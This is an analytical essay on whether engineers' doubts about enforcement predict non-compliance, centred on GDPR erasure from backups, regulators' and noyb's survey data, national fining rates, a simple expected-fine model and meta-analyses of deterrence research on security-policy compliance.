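# Do engineers who doubt that rules can be enforced comply less?

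## What engineers doubt about rules, and what counts as compliance

Regulatory feasibility is whether a rule can work in practice, meaning whether an authority can enforce it and whether the people subject to it can comply. Engineers, security staff and data protection officers often say that a particular rule can't be enforced or can't be complied with. The hypothesis is that engineers who doubt that anyone can enforce a rule follow it less. This is hard to test because people use "doubt", "follow" and "predict" loosely.

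Most of the evidence concerns three bodies of rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to organisations in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer services to people there. National authorities enforce it and can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, requires measures such as risk management, documentation and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, and sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

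A safety policy is an AI company's published statement of the tests, safeguards and limits it will apply to its most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Because the company writes these commitments and can change them, its engineers may doubt them for reasons that would not apply to a law.

### A customer in the backups

One duty under the GDPR shows most of the difficulties. Article 17 gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". A request must rest on one of six grounds, and the organisation can refuse under any of five exceptions, for instance when another law requires it to keep the records.

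Suppose a customer makes a valid deletion request. An engineer can quickly delete the customer's row from the live database, but the row remains in every nightly backup the company still keeps. If a server fails and the company restores one of those backups, the customer's row returns to the live database.

Opening the backups to delete the row there too could make them less useful, because companies rely on intact copies to recover from ransomware. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities questioned organisations about erasure, and half of those authorities raised concerns about backups, according to *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together. The German authorities' chapter in the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026) says that some organisations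 never remove personal data from backups and have no process to stop deleted data from returning when they restore one. The German authorities explain that picking single records out of a backup is technically hard and can damage the integrity of the whole copy.

Regulators also differ on how the duty to erase data applies to backups. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which applies the British version of the GDPR, accepts in *Right to erasure* that data may stay in a backup until the normal schedule overwrites it, provided the organisation puts the data "beyond use" in the meantime and tells the customer so. The Polish authority was stricter. In November 2025 it told organisations that they must also delete data from backup copies and should choose backup systems that make this possible, according to ODO 24's *Data deletion from backups*.

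### Three separate doubts

First, an engineer may think it unlikely that anyone will detect and punish a breach. This is low perceived enforceability. An engineer can easily believe this about backups, since customers cannot look inside them. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019), a paper on data management under new regulation, made a similar point about Facebook, where users can ask for everything tied to an account to be deleted but get no proof that it was.

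The enforcement record gives some support to the engineer's doubt. The EDPB notes that authorities often act in response to an individual complaint, and most of the organisations it heard from had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. The fines it lists include 6,000 euros in the Netherlands, for ignoring removal requests, and 75,000 euros in Finland (70,000 after appeal), partly for keeping data that a parking enforcement company no longer needed. But Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026), in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, count 205 erasure violations that regulators acted on in the GDPR's first five years, or one every nine days. Although that is a lot of cases for one article of one law, it is very few relative to the number of organisations the law covers. An engineer who expects no punishment may still find the deletion itself easy.

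Another engineer, at a hospital already under formal investigation, may be quite sure of getting caught and still believe that the job cannot be done. Perceived achievability is low in this case, meaning that the engineer does not think the rule can work with the technology, time, money and authority available. The 2019 paper raises the question of caches and backups, and in the same discussion it suggests that the likely reply to a demand for thorough deletion would be "this cannot be done", short of rebuilding the system from scratch.

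How far that reply is right depends on the system and on how the rule is read. Sun and colleagues cite tests in which immediate deletion slowed two popular live databases, Redis and PostgreSQL, by up to 20%. They also cite Google's cloud business, which guarantees to erase every copy within 180 days of a request. Google fails if the law requires every copy to be erased at once, but compliance is plainly possible if backups can expire on a schedule. The organisations that answered the authorities were similarly divided. Some said that they could not alter part of a backup which they had to preserve whole, while others overwrite the customer's details with random characters. So an engineer who calls the rule impossible may be describing an old database accurately, or may have a stricter rule in mind than the regulator does.

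The last doubt is whether the rules will be enforced against other companies. An engineer can have a working deletion tool, expect an inspection next year, and still resent spending a month on backups because they believe competitors will leave theirs alone and ship features instead. This belief is separate from the engineer's own risk of punishment. Engineers at a large, visible company might expect the authority to watch them closely and assume it will ignore their small rivals.

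When practitioners talk about rules, they can express several doubts at once. For *Are we there yet?*, Sirur, Nurse and Webb (2018) interviewed 12 practitioners, mostly senior, around the time the GDPR took effect. One, an entrepreneur and security researcher, doubted both enforcement and competitors' compliance, thinking that the British regulator's planned increase in staff was too small for the work ahead and that many companies were just ticking boxes for auditors. An executive at a small data company said that "nobody's going to be fully compliant", whatever a company's size. This could mean that the rule is too hard or that others will not bother, and it is unclear from the remark alone which was meant. A questionnaire with a single item such as "this rule is unrealistic" would leave the same ambiguity in every respondent's answer.

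The interviews measured what people believed, and nobody inspected the companies' systems. The entrepreneur was the most sceptical of the 12 interviewees and the only one without considerable experience of implementing the GDPR, so there was little conduct to compare with those doubts.

These doubts call for different remedies. More inspections should make an engineer who expects no punishment more likely to comply. They would do little for an engineer who thinks the task is impossible, except perhaps encourage symbolic compliance, such as a written erasure policy that leaves the backups unchanged. That engineer needs a tool, or a clear statement that scheduled overwriting is enough. Strictly read, the hypothesis concerns only the doubt about punishment, but many people who say a rule "can't be enforced" mean one of the other doubts.

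### Measuring whether anyone complied

The weakest measure is compliance intention, which is what people say they will do. A researcher describes the erasure request and asks the engineer, "Would you remove this customer from the backups?" Saying yes takes no effort, and the engineer has not yet had to deal with the old database, the deadline or the manager who wants something else done first.

Self-reported conduct is stronger evidence because it concerns something that has already happened. Most of what the EDPB collected is of this kind, but its response rates show how such data can mislead. The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 answers. At four of the authorities that contacted the most organisations, response rates ranged from 0.6% to 14%. Possible reasons include fear that an answer might trigger an investigation and having no procedure for erasure requests.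 The organisations that didn't answer may well be the ones that handle deletion from backups worst. Admissions of non-compliance are more credible here than claims of compliance, because a company has little motive to tell its own regulator falsely that it never deletes from backups.

Self-report has a further weakness when a study also asks about beliefs. When engineers report both their doubts and their conduct in one questionnaire, the answers can be correlated for reasons unrelated to behaviour, such as mood, a wish to look consistent, or a need for an excuse. This same-source bias inflates correlations.

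Observed compliance avoids the problem because someone else does the checking. In *Leave No Data Behind*, Rupp, Syrmoudis and Grossklags (2022) sent erasure requests to 90 online services and checked the results. This kind of test can detect a service that ignores its customers' requests, but not data left in a backup. Finding that data requires someone to inspect the systems or read the code.

In *Sorry for bugging you so much*, Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined code written by 30 professional developers, whom they paid 315 euros each to work on a health app in a laboratory. The developers first repaired the app's backup function, so they all knew it existed, and then processed a user's deletion request. Deleting the user from the live database made the feature work, but compliance also required deleting or anonymising the copy in the backup. Ten developers said that the backup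 data had to be removed, but only two deleted it. Across this task and two others, 79 of 90 submissions broke the GDPR, even though the researchers had told 20 of the 30 developers to make their solutions privacy-compliant and had let ten of those 20 chat with a privacy expert.

The gap between ten and two is a reason to be cautious about the weaker measures, although some developers may have thought of the backup only during the interviews, which came after the programming and invited them to reflect. The study also provides little evidence about enforcement, because the developers were writing code in a university laboratory and faced no risk of a fine. The reasons they gave had more to do with missing knowledge and with requirements that seemed too complex, so engineers can break a rule without doubting it.

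The strongest measure is actual harm reduction, meaning fewer people whose supposedly deleted records leak or resurface after a restore. That is the rule's purpose, but compliance doesn't always reduce harm, and breaking the rule doesn't always cause it. The ICO thinks that data left in a backup but put beyond use may be unlikely to pose a significant risk, depending on the context, so a company could fall short of the strict Polish reading and hurt nobody. Another company could edit its backups to comply, but so clumsily that it cannot recover its patients' records after an attack. Harm also depends on attackers, luck and much else outside the engineer's control. Observed compliance is therefore the best fit for a hypothesis about whether engineers follow rules, even though harm matters more.

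### Correlation, forecast and cause

To call doubt a "predictor" of non-compliance can mean three things, and each needs a different kind of study.

The question may be only whether, at a given moment, engineers with more doubt about enforcement comply less. One survey can show that correlation, preferably with compliance inspected rather than self-reported, but it wouldn't explain why the two go together. Sirur and colleagues found that large companies and security-minded small ones were generally confident about the GDPR, while other small companies were short of resources and less sure that they had complied. Company size could therefore produce both doubt and poor practice, without either causing the other.

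An invented example shows how company size could produce a gap in compliance even if doubt had no effect. Suppose there are 100 small companies and 100 large ones, and engineers at 80 of the small companies and 20 of the large ones doubt that the rule can be enforced. Suppose also that 30% of small companies and 70% of large ones clear their backups, whether or not their engineers doubt the rule. Then 38 of the 100 doubting companies comply (24 small and 14 large), compared with 62 of the other 100 (6 small and 56 large), a gap of 24 percentage points.

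Failing to comply can also lead engineers to express doubt. An engineer who never got round to making backups has a reason to say, when asked a year later, that it was impossible anyway.

Saying that doubt forecasts compliance is a stronger claim. If a researcher records the doubt in January and someone inspects the backups in June, the January answers must improve the prediction of the June results beyond what company size and past conduct already provide. This takes a study that follows the same people over time and, ideally, a test on companies whose data weren't used to build the forecast. Doubt can forecast compliance without affecting it. In the invented example, an authority that knew nothing about company size could use doubt quite well to decide where to send its inspectors.

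To test whether doubt about enforcement reduces compliance, a study has to change that belief and keep everything else the same. Suppose an authority writes to a random half of a list of companies that it will inspect their backups in the autumn. It sends the other half a letter that reminds them that the erasure duty covers backups but doesn't mention an inspection. Both groups need a reminder because otherwise the reminder alone might explain any difference between them. The authority then inspects both halves. If the companies that expected an inspection comply better, the expectation caused the difference. Where nobody can randomise, a rougher method is to compare a country where enforcement suddenly changed with a similar one where it didn't.

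Achievability is harder to test this way. Giving engineers a deletion tool makes them more confident that they can meet the rule, but it also makes the rule easier to meet, so researchers could not tell which of the two caused any improvement in compliance. A cleaner experiment would change only what engineers believe, for instance by showing half of them that a company with the same database already meets the rule.

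Studies of this last kind are scarce. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of AI practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. Of these, 106 mainly used interviews, with 27 participants on average, while 28 used surveys and two ran controlled experiments.

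## How practitioners come to expect enforcement or to doubt it

Few practitioners have worked for an organisation fined under the GDPR. The EDPB's annual report for 2025 lists fines by country that add up to 2,161 (EDPB, 2026). In *Evidence-based GDPR Optimisation*, the campaign group noyb puts the number of EU businesses at 30 million and notes that almost all of them process personal data. That makes about one fine that year for every 14,000 businesses, even counting fines on public bodies. Engineers' beliefs about enforcement therefore usually come from something other than experience of a fine. They may come from regulators' announcements, fines on other companies, talk within the trade, or years without any checks.

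Most of the evidence on these influences comes from managers and from data protection officers, whom companies appoint to monitor their compliance with the GDPR, and little comes from engineers. The researchers measured beliefs and, in places, what people said their organisations did, but none of them inspected any systems.

### Expectations before the first fines

When Sirur, Nurse and Webb interviewed 12 practitioners in 2018, there was no record of GDPR enforcement to judge by. All 12 agreed that the law would do good only if the courts enforced it pragmatically, and their organisations had planned their compliance on the assumption that the courts would do so. Few of them seem to have worried that the law would go unenforced. Most organisations, including large ones, feared that the ICO might disagree with them about responsible practice and penalise them despite their best efforts.

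The interviewees were waiting for court cases. A security executive at a Fortune 500 company told Sirur and colleagues that a lot would depend on how people interpreted the law before and after the first case, since "appropriateness is in the eye of the beholder". The sceptical entrepreneur among the 12 interviewees expected lawyers to settle most matters in "a negotiation around the table", and thought the average company would protect data only enough to limit its financial losses from a breach. On that view, a company's effort depends on how harshly it expects the courts to punish failures.

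The regulator had already tried to shape these expectations in 2017, when the head of the ICO, Elizabeth Denham, said publicly that the office wanted to enforce the GDPR sensibly. The smaller British organisations in the study trusted the ICO and relied heavily on its guidance. An announcement like Denham's can reassure a company that is trying to comply, but one that isn't trying could take it as a promise of leniency. We can't tell from the interviews whether any did. Sirur and colleagues found most of their interviewees through their own professional and academic contacts, and they warn that organisations uneasy about their compliance may have been unwilling to talk.

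### noyb's survey of 2023

In November 2023, after more than five years of enforcement, noyb surveyed 1,048 data protection professionals working in European companies, and it published the results as *DPO survey* (2024). Its 65 questions covered compliance, the obstacles respondents met inside their companies, and which actions by the authorities made a difference. Among the obstacles, 46% reported pressure from sales and marketing to limit compliance.

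noyb has a stake in the answers. At the time it had more than 800 cases before the authorities, most of which had been pending for over two years, and it wants the authorities to impose more fines and publish them. Its honorary chairman, Max Schrems, summed up the professionals' advice as "impose high fines and make them public". The respondents may have a stake too. A data protection officer who asks the board for money has a better argument when a competitor has just paid a large fine. Neither interest makes the figures wrong, but noyb describes them as "objective insider data", and that is too generous.

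In the best-known result, 74.4% of respondents thought an authority would find "relevant violations" if it visited an average company. The figure measures professionals' opinions rather than how many companies break the law. It is consistent with another answer, in which 59% said that most companies "mostly" comply with the GDPR's core rules, because a company can answer every access request on time and still have deleted customers' data in its backups.

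The 74.4% figure is also weak evidence of whether these respondents expect punishment. A company is fined only if an authority inspects it, finds the violation and then decides to fine it. The respondents were confident that an authority would find violations if it looked. But noyb reports that in more than 800 cases it had not seen any authority inspect a company on site. An officer could consistently believe that an inspector would find the undeleted backups but that none will ever come.

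Another question in noyb's survey came closer to the belief itself, asking whether the deterrent effect of the GDPR had faded. In the report's text, 35.8% agree and 31.2% disagree, but the chart appears to reverse these figures. Either way, about a third agreed, about a third disagreed and the rest took neither side. A gap of under five points could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The survey therefore supports the claim that data protection professionals are divided about the threat of enforcement, but not the stronger claim that they have generally stopped believing in it.

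The professionals agreed more about what influences decision makers. Two-thirds (67.4%) said that a decision that fined their own company would influence decision makers towards more compliance. Fewer said the same of high fines on other organisations (61.5%) and of fines on other firms in general (51.6%). About half (52%) said that another company's loss of reputation had a positive effect on their own company.

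These figures show what professionals think drives compliance, but noyb did not test whether companies that fear fines comply more. Since fines are so rare, most of the 67.4% were presumably predicting how their managers would react to something that had never happened to them. A year later, noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) presented the same percentages under the words "more fines = more compliance", which goes well beyond what the survey asked. Experiments that vary the threat of a fine and then measure conduct are better evidence of its effect.

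Still, data protection officers see their own managers react to news of enforcement, so their opinion is reasonable evidence that senior managers discuss fines, but much weaker evidence that engineers change their backup routines afterwards.

### The follow-up survey of 2025

noyb ran another survey from 3 to 14 July 2025. It received 1,190 responses and analysed 510, after dropping people who had answered less than 75% of the questions and people whose companies the GDPR doesn't cover. It recruited through its own social media accounts and through GDPRtoday, its weekly newsletter with more than 13,000 business subscribers. People who follow a campaign group may well be more critical of the authorities than their colleagues are, and if noyb found its 2023 respondents in the same way, the same caution applies to them.

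noyb is open about other limits. Most respondents worked in organisations with 500 or more employees, although most companies that handle personal data are small or medium-sized. Ireland, Denmark and Germany had too many respondents for their population, and Italy, Spain and Poland too few. When noyb asked how long each GDPR task took, the respondents' answers added up to more hours than anyone could realistically work in a week. noyb kept the ranking of the tasks and gave up on the totals. If people misjudge their own working hours this badly, their estimates of what influences their managers may not be very precise either.

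The later survey concentrates on workload and reform, so it can't show whether expectations of enforcement rose or fell after 2023. The GDPR requires a company to have a contract with each supplier that processes data for it, such as a cloud provider, and 80.4% of respondents called these contracts hardly enforceable and mere "paper compliance". According to 85% of respondents, the suppliers often have the dominant market power, and noyb adds that their contracts can make it prohibitively expensive for a customer to exercise its rights or can send any dispute to a court in the United States. Respondents who doubt that a customer can hold Amazon or Microsoft to a contract could still expect the national authority to fine the customer, so the 80.4% figure could easily mislead as a measure of whether practitioners expect enforcement by the authorities.

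Most respondents wanted the authorities to have a more direct route to suppliers, and 84.7% said enforcement would become more likely if the law placed the duty directly on suppliers. Among those working at companies that decide how data is used, 82% said that risk assessments reach a predefined outcome, which is a complaint about their own employers more than about regulators.

noyb had a use for these results as well. The European Commission had proposed to change the GDPR through a package called the Digital Omnibus, and noyb argued in *GDPR Omnibus* that the professionals' answers often pointed in the opposite direction.

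### How a fine on one organisation reaches the others

The most detailed study of how news of fines spreads is the ICO's *Effectiveness of CMPs* (2014), which predates the GDPR. From April 2010 the ICO could impose civil monetary penalties (CMPs) of up to £500,000 for serious breaches of British data protection law, and the study examined what they had achieved. Researchers wrote to people at organisations that the ICO had fined and interviewed the 14 out of 42 who came forward. They also surveyed 85 other organisations online, mainly in the public sector, to find out how far news of the fines had spread.

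All 14 fined organisations said that managers now took data protection more seriously. Almost all had introduced or repeated training, and four had completely overhauled their information security. Some used the fine to remind staff what careless handling of data could cost. They did this even though nine thought the amount unfair.

But organisations that are fined don't necessarily learn that the regulator will catch them. All 14 organisations had reported their own breaches to the ICO, and five were surprised when it announced that it meant to fine them. An organisation could conclude from this that fines are likely in general, or only that they are likely for those that report themselves. The second conclusion would make it less willing to report its next breach. The published findings don't show which conclusion the organisations drew.

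Among the other organisations that had heard about fines, six in ten said their managers had become more supportive. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported from the same research that nearly half of organisations review their policies and practices after news of a fine in their sector. *UK review of the impact of the ICO's civil monetary penalties* (2014) records that the ICO took this as a sign that its penalties gave others an incentive to "get it right first time". The sample is small, though. Six in ten of at most 85 organisations is at most 51, and only 14 of the 85 were private companies. All of them were also describing their own good behaviour in a study the regulator had commissioned. Reviewing a policy also takes little effort and may leave the systems unchanged.

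The interviews also show how people reason from other organisations' fines. One of the fined bodies had looked up earlier cases and found a police force that had lost similar data. The police had no training or policies in place, yet the ICO fined both organisations £70,000. Another interviewee had looked at the ICO's three bands and expected a fine in the lowest, and later saw an organisation with what looked like a worse breach pay nearly half as much. These people expected fines to follow a consistent scale and complained of unfairness when the amounts seemed arbitrary. A person who can't see what a fine depends on may also doubt that better practice would reduce it.

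A larger fine doesn't necessarily have a larger effect on other organisations. In 2019 the ICO announced that it intended to fine British Airways and Marriott very large sums under the GDPR. Soon afterwards, only 6% of organisations had taken action, according to Digitalisation World's *More than half of UK businesses are still not fully GDPR compliant*. The figure comes from a commercial survey whose sponsor had a reason to portray British companies as complacent, so it deserves less weight than the ICO's study. Still, a low figure is plausible, because a small company may see an airline fined and conclude that the regulator is focusing on large companies.

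noyb's respondents made a similar distinction between near and distant enforcement. They thought decisions by foreign regulators had little influence on their companies. If that is right, a record fine in Dublin does not do much to persuade an engineer in Rotterdam, who will care more about what the Dutch authority has done.

Practitioners probably hear much of this news from colleagues, but these studies barely examine how it spreads. The ICO's researchers asked whether organisations had heard of fines and what they did next, but did not track how news passed between security teams. The results noyb published do not separate what officers had read in a decision from what they had heard at a conference. Bad information can also spread by word of mouth. One consultant told Sirur and colleagues about people who took a course of a couple of days, called themselves GDPR experts and gave incorrect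 advice.

### Guidance, secrecy and delay

According to noyb's respondents, official guidance does much less than fines to persuade the people in charge. In 2023, 46% said that the EDPB's guidelines were not influential and 23% found them somewhat influential. The small British companies in the 2018 interviews valued the ICO's guidance highly, but they were answering a different question. Guidance can tell an engineer who already wants to comply what to do about backups, but it gives a reluctant manager no new reason to pay for the work, because it doesn't make a fine any more likely.

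Stakeholders told the Commission that the guidelines were often too long and too theoretical, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). An engineer may ignore such guidelines for reasons unrelated to enforcement.

Fines can affect other companies' expectations only if those companies hear about them. noyb complains that many authorities publish only some of their decisions or none at all, citing Germany as an example. German authorities imposed 499 fines in 2025, more than authorities in any other country except Slovakia. An engineer in Munich could know of only two or three of them and believe that the authorities hardly ever act.

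Informal settlements similarly limit what outsiders can see. By the time of the Commission's report, authorities had resolved over 20,000 complaints through what it calls "amicable settlement". The Commission praises the procedure for resolving complaints quickly and to the complainant's satisfaction, and it may well be the best result for a person whose data is finally deleted. But other companies never hear about the settlement, and the company that settled learns that a complaint can end without a penalty.

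Delay is harder to judge. Some of noyb's cases have dragged on for years, but noyb tends to bring difficult complaints against large companies. The Commission gives median handling times of between one and 12 months, depending on the country, and of three months or less in Ireland, which people often accuse of slowness. Medians don't show how long the slowest cases take, and those are often the famous ones. WhatsApp challenged a 2021 EDPB decision in court. The court first dismissed the action as inadmissible, and the EU's highest court didn't rule on WhatsApp's appeal until February 2026. Practitioners who follow only the large cases will get the impression that enforcement takes five years.

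Ordinary companies sometimes wait that long too. In Denmark, where courts set the fines, the authority pursued a furniture company, ILVA, for keeping personal data too long. The case ran from 2018 to 2025. A district court set a fine of about 13,300 euros, and the High Court raised it to about 200,700 euros, the level the authority had originally proposed. For much of that time, someone at another Danish retailer who followed the case would have believed that keeping old customer records led to only a small fine.

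### How often cases end in a fine

Few cases end in a fine, which may support practitioners' doubts about enforcement. noyb calculated from EDPB statistics that, on average, 1.3% of cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in one. The Commission's figures imply a similar rate of 1.2%, based on over 6,680 fines and about 570,000 cases over roughly five and a half years. Those cases comprise over 100,000 complaints a year and a total of over 20,000 investigations that authorities opened on their own initiative.

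The rate is low, but it differs from the chance that a company which breaks the rules will pay a fine. Some complaints are unfounded, and several people may complain about the same company. Authorities also issue warnings, reprimands and orders, which can cost a company more than a small fine. German authorities alone imposed corrective measures in 3,261 decisions in 2022. For these reasons, 1.3% is an underestimate of how often a justified complaint has consequences. However, most violations never become a case. For a violation that customers can't see, such as data left in a backup, the chance of a fine is probably far below 1.3%.

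noyb compares data protection with road traffic. In 2022 the Spanish authority received 15,128 complaints and issued 378 fines, while Spanish drivers received 3.7 million speeding tickets. The comparison conveys how unusual a GDPR fine is, but speed cameras detect offences automatically and the evidence takes seconds to check. A fairer comparison would use another area where an inspector has to read documents and question staff.

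The averages also hide very large differences between countries. The table combines noyb's rates with the EDPB's 2025 figures, from which the average fine is calculated.

| Country | Cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 | Fines in 2025 | Average fine in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | 542 | €865 |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | 81 | €9,661 |
| Croatia | 2.54% | 13 | €517,346 |
| Ireland | 0.26% | 4 | €132.7 million |
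| France | 0.10% | 84 | €5.8 million |
| Netherlands | 0.03% | 4 | €301,250 |

Slovakia issued a quarter of all the data protection fines in 2025, but together they came to less than half a million euros. Ireland issued four, which made up almost half of the total of about 1.15 billion euros (the EDPB gives 1.146 billion in its text and 1.161 billion in its table). A Slovak engineer therefore has some reason to expect a fine but little reason to fear it. An engineer in Ireland has less reason to expect a fine but more reason to fear one, at least at the large technology companies that have their European headquarters there.

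Some of the older rates may be out of date. France received 12,193 complaints in 2022. If it received a similar number in 2025, its 84 fines that year would be about 0.7% of complaints, several times the rate that noyb found for earlier years. A French officer who still held an opinion formed in 2021 would now be too pessimistic about enforcement.

The Commission views the overall enforcement record more favourably. It writes that increased enforcement, including the large fines on technology companies, has led private companies to "take data protection seriously". Its source is a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, which interviewed the data protection authorities. The claim therefore reflects what regulators believe about companies, just as noyb's figures reflect what officers believe about their managers.

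A survey of businesses in Ireland suggests that businesses can worry about fines even where fines are rare. In 2024, 59% said they were concerned about a GDPR fine, compared with 58% a year earlier, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Reputation-risk fear propels GDPR compliance bid* (2024). The share who thought the risks of non-compliance were increasing rose from 70% to 82%. Reputation came ahead of fines among the factors that the businesses said determined how much data protection risk they would accept. The accountancy firm Forvis Mazars and the law firm McCann FitzGerald commissioned the research. Companies like these sell compliance advice, so they have as much reason to report worry as noyb has to report that violations go unpunished.

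A manager can think a fine very unlikely and still worry about it, because a single fine could be ruinous. That may be why the Irish businesses seem more anxious than their regulator's fining rate would justify, or they may have noticed the size of the fines on Meta but not their number. To find out, surveys would have to ask separately about the chance of a fine and its likely size. Asking officers in Slovakia and the Netherlands the same questions would also help, because their authorities fine at very different rates. If Dutch and Slovak officers expected fines equally often, that would suggest that the local record has little influence on what people believe.

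## Doubting that a breach will be caught and punished

Managers who think a fine is unlikely have a financial reason not to comply. Deterrence theory, which security researchers borrowed from criminology in the 1980s, holds more generally that people break rules less when they expect punishment to be certain, severe and quick. In *Common Misunderstandings of Deterrence Theory in Information Systems Research*, Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2022) trace these three conditions to the 18th-century writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham.

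### The expected-punishment model

In its simplest form the theory treats a company as weighing one cost against another. Let *C* be the cost of complying, *p* the managers' own estimate of the chance that the company will pay a fine if it doesn't comply, and *F* the fine they expect. The company complies when

*C* < *p* × *F*

Suppose it would cost €200,000 to clear deleted customers out of a company's backups, and the managers expect a fine of €10 million if the authority catches them. The work costs less than the expected fine if they put the chance of being fined above 2% (€200,000 divided by €10 million). At 3%, they expect to lose €300,000 on average by leaving the backups alone, so they pay for the work. If they come to believe that the chance is only 1%, the expected loss falls to €100,000 and they don't pay for it, even if the law, the backups and the authority haven't changed.

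A slow authority can have the same effect as a lenient one. If the managers discount future costs at 10% a year, a fine that arrives in five years counts for 62% as much as one that arrives today. At a 3% chance of being fined, the expected fine falls from €300,000 to about €186,000, which is less than the cost of the work, so the company doesn't comply. The delay raises the threshold from 2% to 3.2%. A seven-year case, like the Danish one against ILVA, would raise it to 3.9%.

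Doubt changes the decision only when it lowers the estimated chance of a fine below the threshold. Managers who lower their estimate from 10% to 4% still comply if the fine would come at once. A survey of many companies should nevertheless find a fairly smooth relationship between doubt and compliance, because companies face different costs and some are always close to their own threshold.

Compliance must also lower the chance of a fine. In the model above, a company that complies is never fined. If the managers think they would still face a 1.5% chance of a fine after doing the work, perhaps because fines seem arbitrary to them, the work saves them only €150,000 in expected fines and isn't worth the money. Some of the fined organisations in the ICO's 2014 study seem to have held a similar view.

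The model fits managers better than engineers, because an engineer would spend a month on the backups but the company would pay the fine. An engineer's doubts about whether the authority will punish a breach may therefore matter less than their manager's, unless the employer also punishes staff who break the rule.

### What surveys of employees have found

Most research on the theory in this field concerns employers' rules. A company writes an information security policy that tells staff, for instance, to lock their screens or not to share passwords. Researchers then measure the policy's perceived enforceability by asking employees how likely and how severe they think punishment would be. The outcome is usually compliance intention, which is whether employees intend to follow the policy.

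Trang and Brendel (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, combined 35 such studies with 10,547 observations in total. They found that employees who expected formal punishment to be more certain reported better compliance. The average correlation was .332, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that one measure predicts the other perfectly. The correlation was .289 for the severity of formal punishment and .219 for its speed, although only four studies had asked about speed.

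Squaring .332 gives .11, so differences in expected certainty account for about 11% of the variation in compliance. That figure makes the relationship sound weaker than it is. If we split employees into two equal groups by how certain they think punishment is, and both measures follow a normal distribution, about 61% of the group that thinks it more certain will have above-median compliance, compared with 39% of the other group. A security manager would notice that gap, but would still be wrong about roughly four employees in ten if they used the belief alone to guess whose compliance is above the median.

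The gap is almost the same as in the invented example of 200 companies, where company size explained all of it. A correlation of .332 could therefore arise even if doubt had no effect.

Trang and Brendel also corrected their correlations for the unreliability of questionnaires, so their figures are higher than those the original researchers reported. The correction is standard, but it estimates what researchers would find if their questionnaires were perfectly reliable.

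### Why the studies disagree

In the individual studies, the uncorrected correlations range from .02 to .695 for certainty and from −.066, which is slightly in the wrong direction, to .54 for severity. Trang and Brendel calculate that sampling and measurement error explain only about 12% of the variation between studies in the certainty correlations, so most of it reflects real differences in the people, rules or questions.

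They report a 95% confidence interval of .278 to .386 for the average correlation between certainty and compliance, so the average is fairly well established. The 80% credibility interval, from .108 to .557, describes how much the true correlation varies from one setting to another. This wider interval is the relevant one for applying the result to a particular company. A correlation of .108 would account for about 1% of the variation in compliance, and one of .557 for about 31%.

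Culture explains part of the spread. Trang and Brendel used a published score for each country's "power distance", meaning how far people accept unequal power. The correlation for certainty was .560 in high-scoring countries, such as China and South Korea, and .291 in low-scoring ones, such as the United States, Finland and Germany. It was also higher in countries where people dislike uncertainty more (.449 against .317).

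These comparisons are less reliable than they look. Only eight studies came from high power-distance countries, and those studies differed from the rest in more than culture. Hovav and D'Arcy put similar questions to employees in the United States and South Korea, and Trang and Brendel's table shows a smaller difference in the same direction for that pair, .30 against .40. Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020), in *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*, object to using country scores at all, because people within a country vary and a national average may describe a particular employee badly.

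The type of conduct matters too. Certainty of punishment had a stronger correlation in studies of compliance (.411) than in studies of violations (.272). Trang and Brendel had expected fear of punishment to explain violations better than compliance, since criminologists developed the theory to explain crime. Severity showed no significant difference between the two, but it had a stronger relationship with conduct that was at least partly malicious, such as unauthorised access (.403), than with harmless-seeming lapses (.242), the usual category for an engineer who leaves customers' data in a backup.

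Trang and Brendel suggest that people avoid risk more when they think of compliance as a gain. Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. In a study of compliance, such a person agrees both that the company would catch violations and that they will follow the policy, which strengthens the expected correlation. In a study of violations, the same habit weakens it, because the person agrees both that they would be punished and that they might break the rule. The compliance studies also asked almost entirely about people's own workplaces, while most of the violation studies described an imaginary employee and asked respondents whether they would do the same. The gap between .411 and .272 may therefore have little to do with any real difference between compliance and violation.

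### Attitudes, norms and security culture

Expected punishment would not be the best predictor even with a correlation of .411. *Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) combined 25 studies of compliance with security policies and compared 17 factors. The table gives some of the standardised effect sizes, which can be read roughly like correlations. The last two columns separate studies that asked about "the security policy" in general from those that asked about one rule, such as updating antivirus software.

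| Factor | All studies | General policy | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude towards complying | .571 | – | – |
| Personal norms and ethics | .543 | – | – |
| Beliefs about what others expect | .536 | .631 | .198 |
| Commitment of top management | .470 | – | – |
| Certainty of detection | .411 | .452 | .259 |
| Severity of punishment | .111 | .286 | .044 |
| Rewards | .048 | .084 | −.148 |

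Attitudes and norms have the strongest links with compliance, certainty of detection is in the middle, and severity of punishment is among the weakest. Cram and colleagues conclude that punishments and rewards, the factors managers can most easily change, have the weakest links. That is true of severity and rewards, but certainty of detection has a stronger link, and managers can change it too, for instance by checking more often.

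The order in the first column also changes when researchers ask about a specific rule. The effect size for other people's expectations then drops to .198, below the .259 for detection. Engineers' doubts usually concern a specific rule, so the last column may describe them better. But Trang and Brendel found no significant difference between general and specific measures.

Estimates for punishment severity also vary. A larger analysis by Cram and colleagues in 2019 put both detection certainty and punishment severity in the medium range, between .30 and .50, according to *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, a table of 53 studies published between 2000 and 2022. The figure of .111 from two years earlier is therefore not a good reason to think that the size of a punishment is irrelevant.

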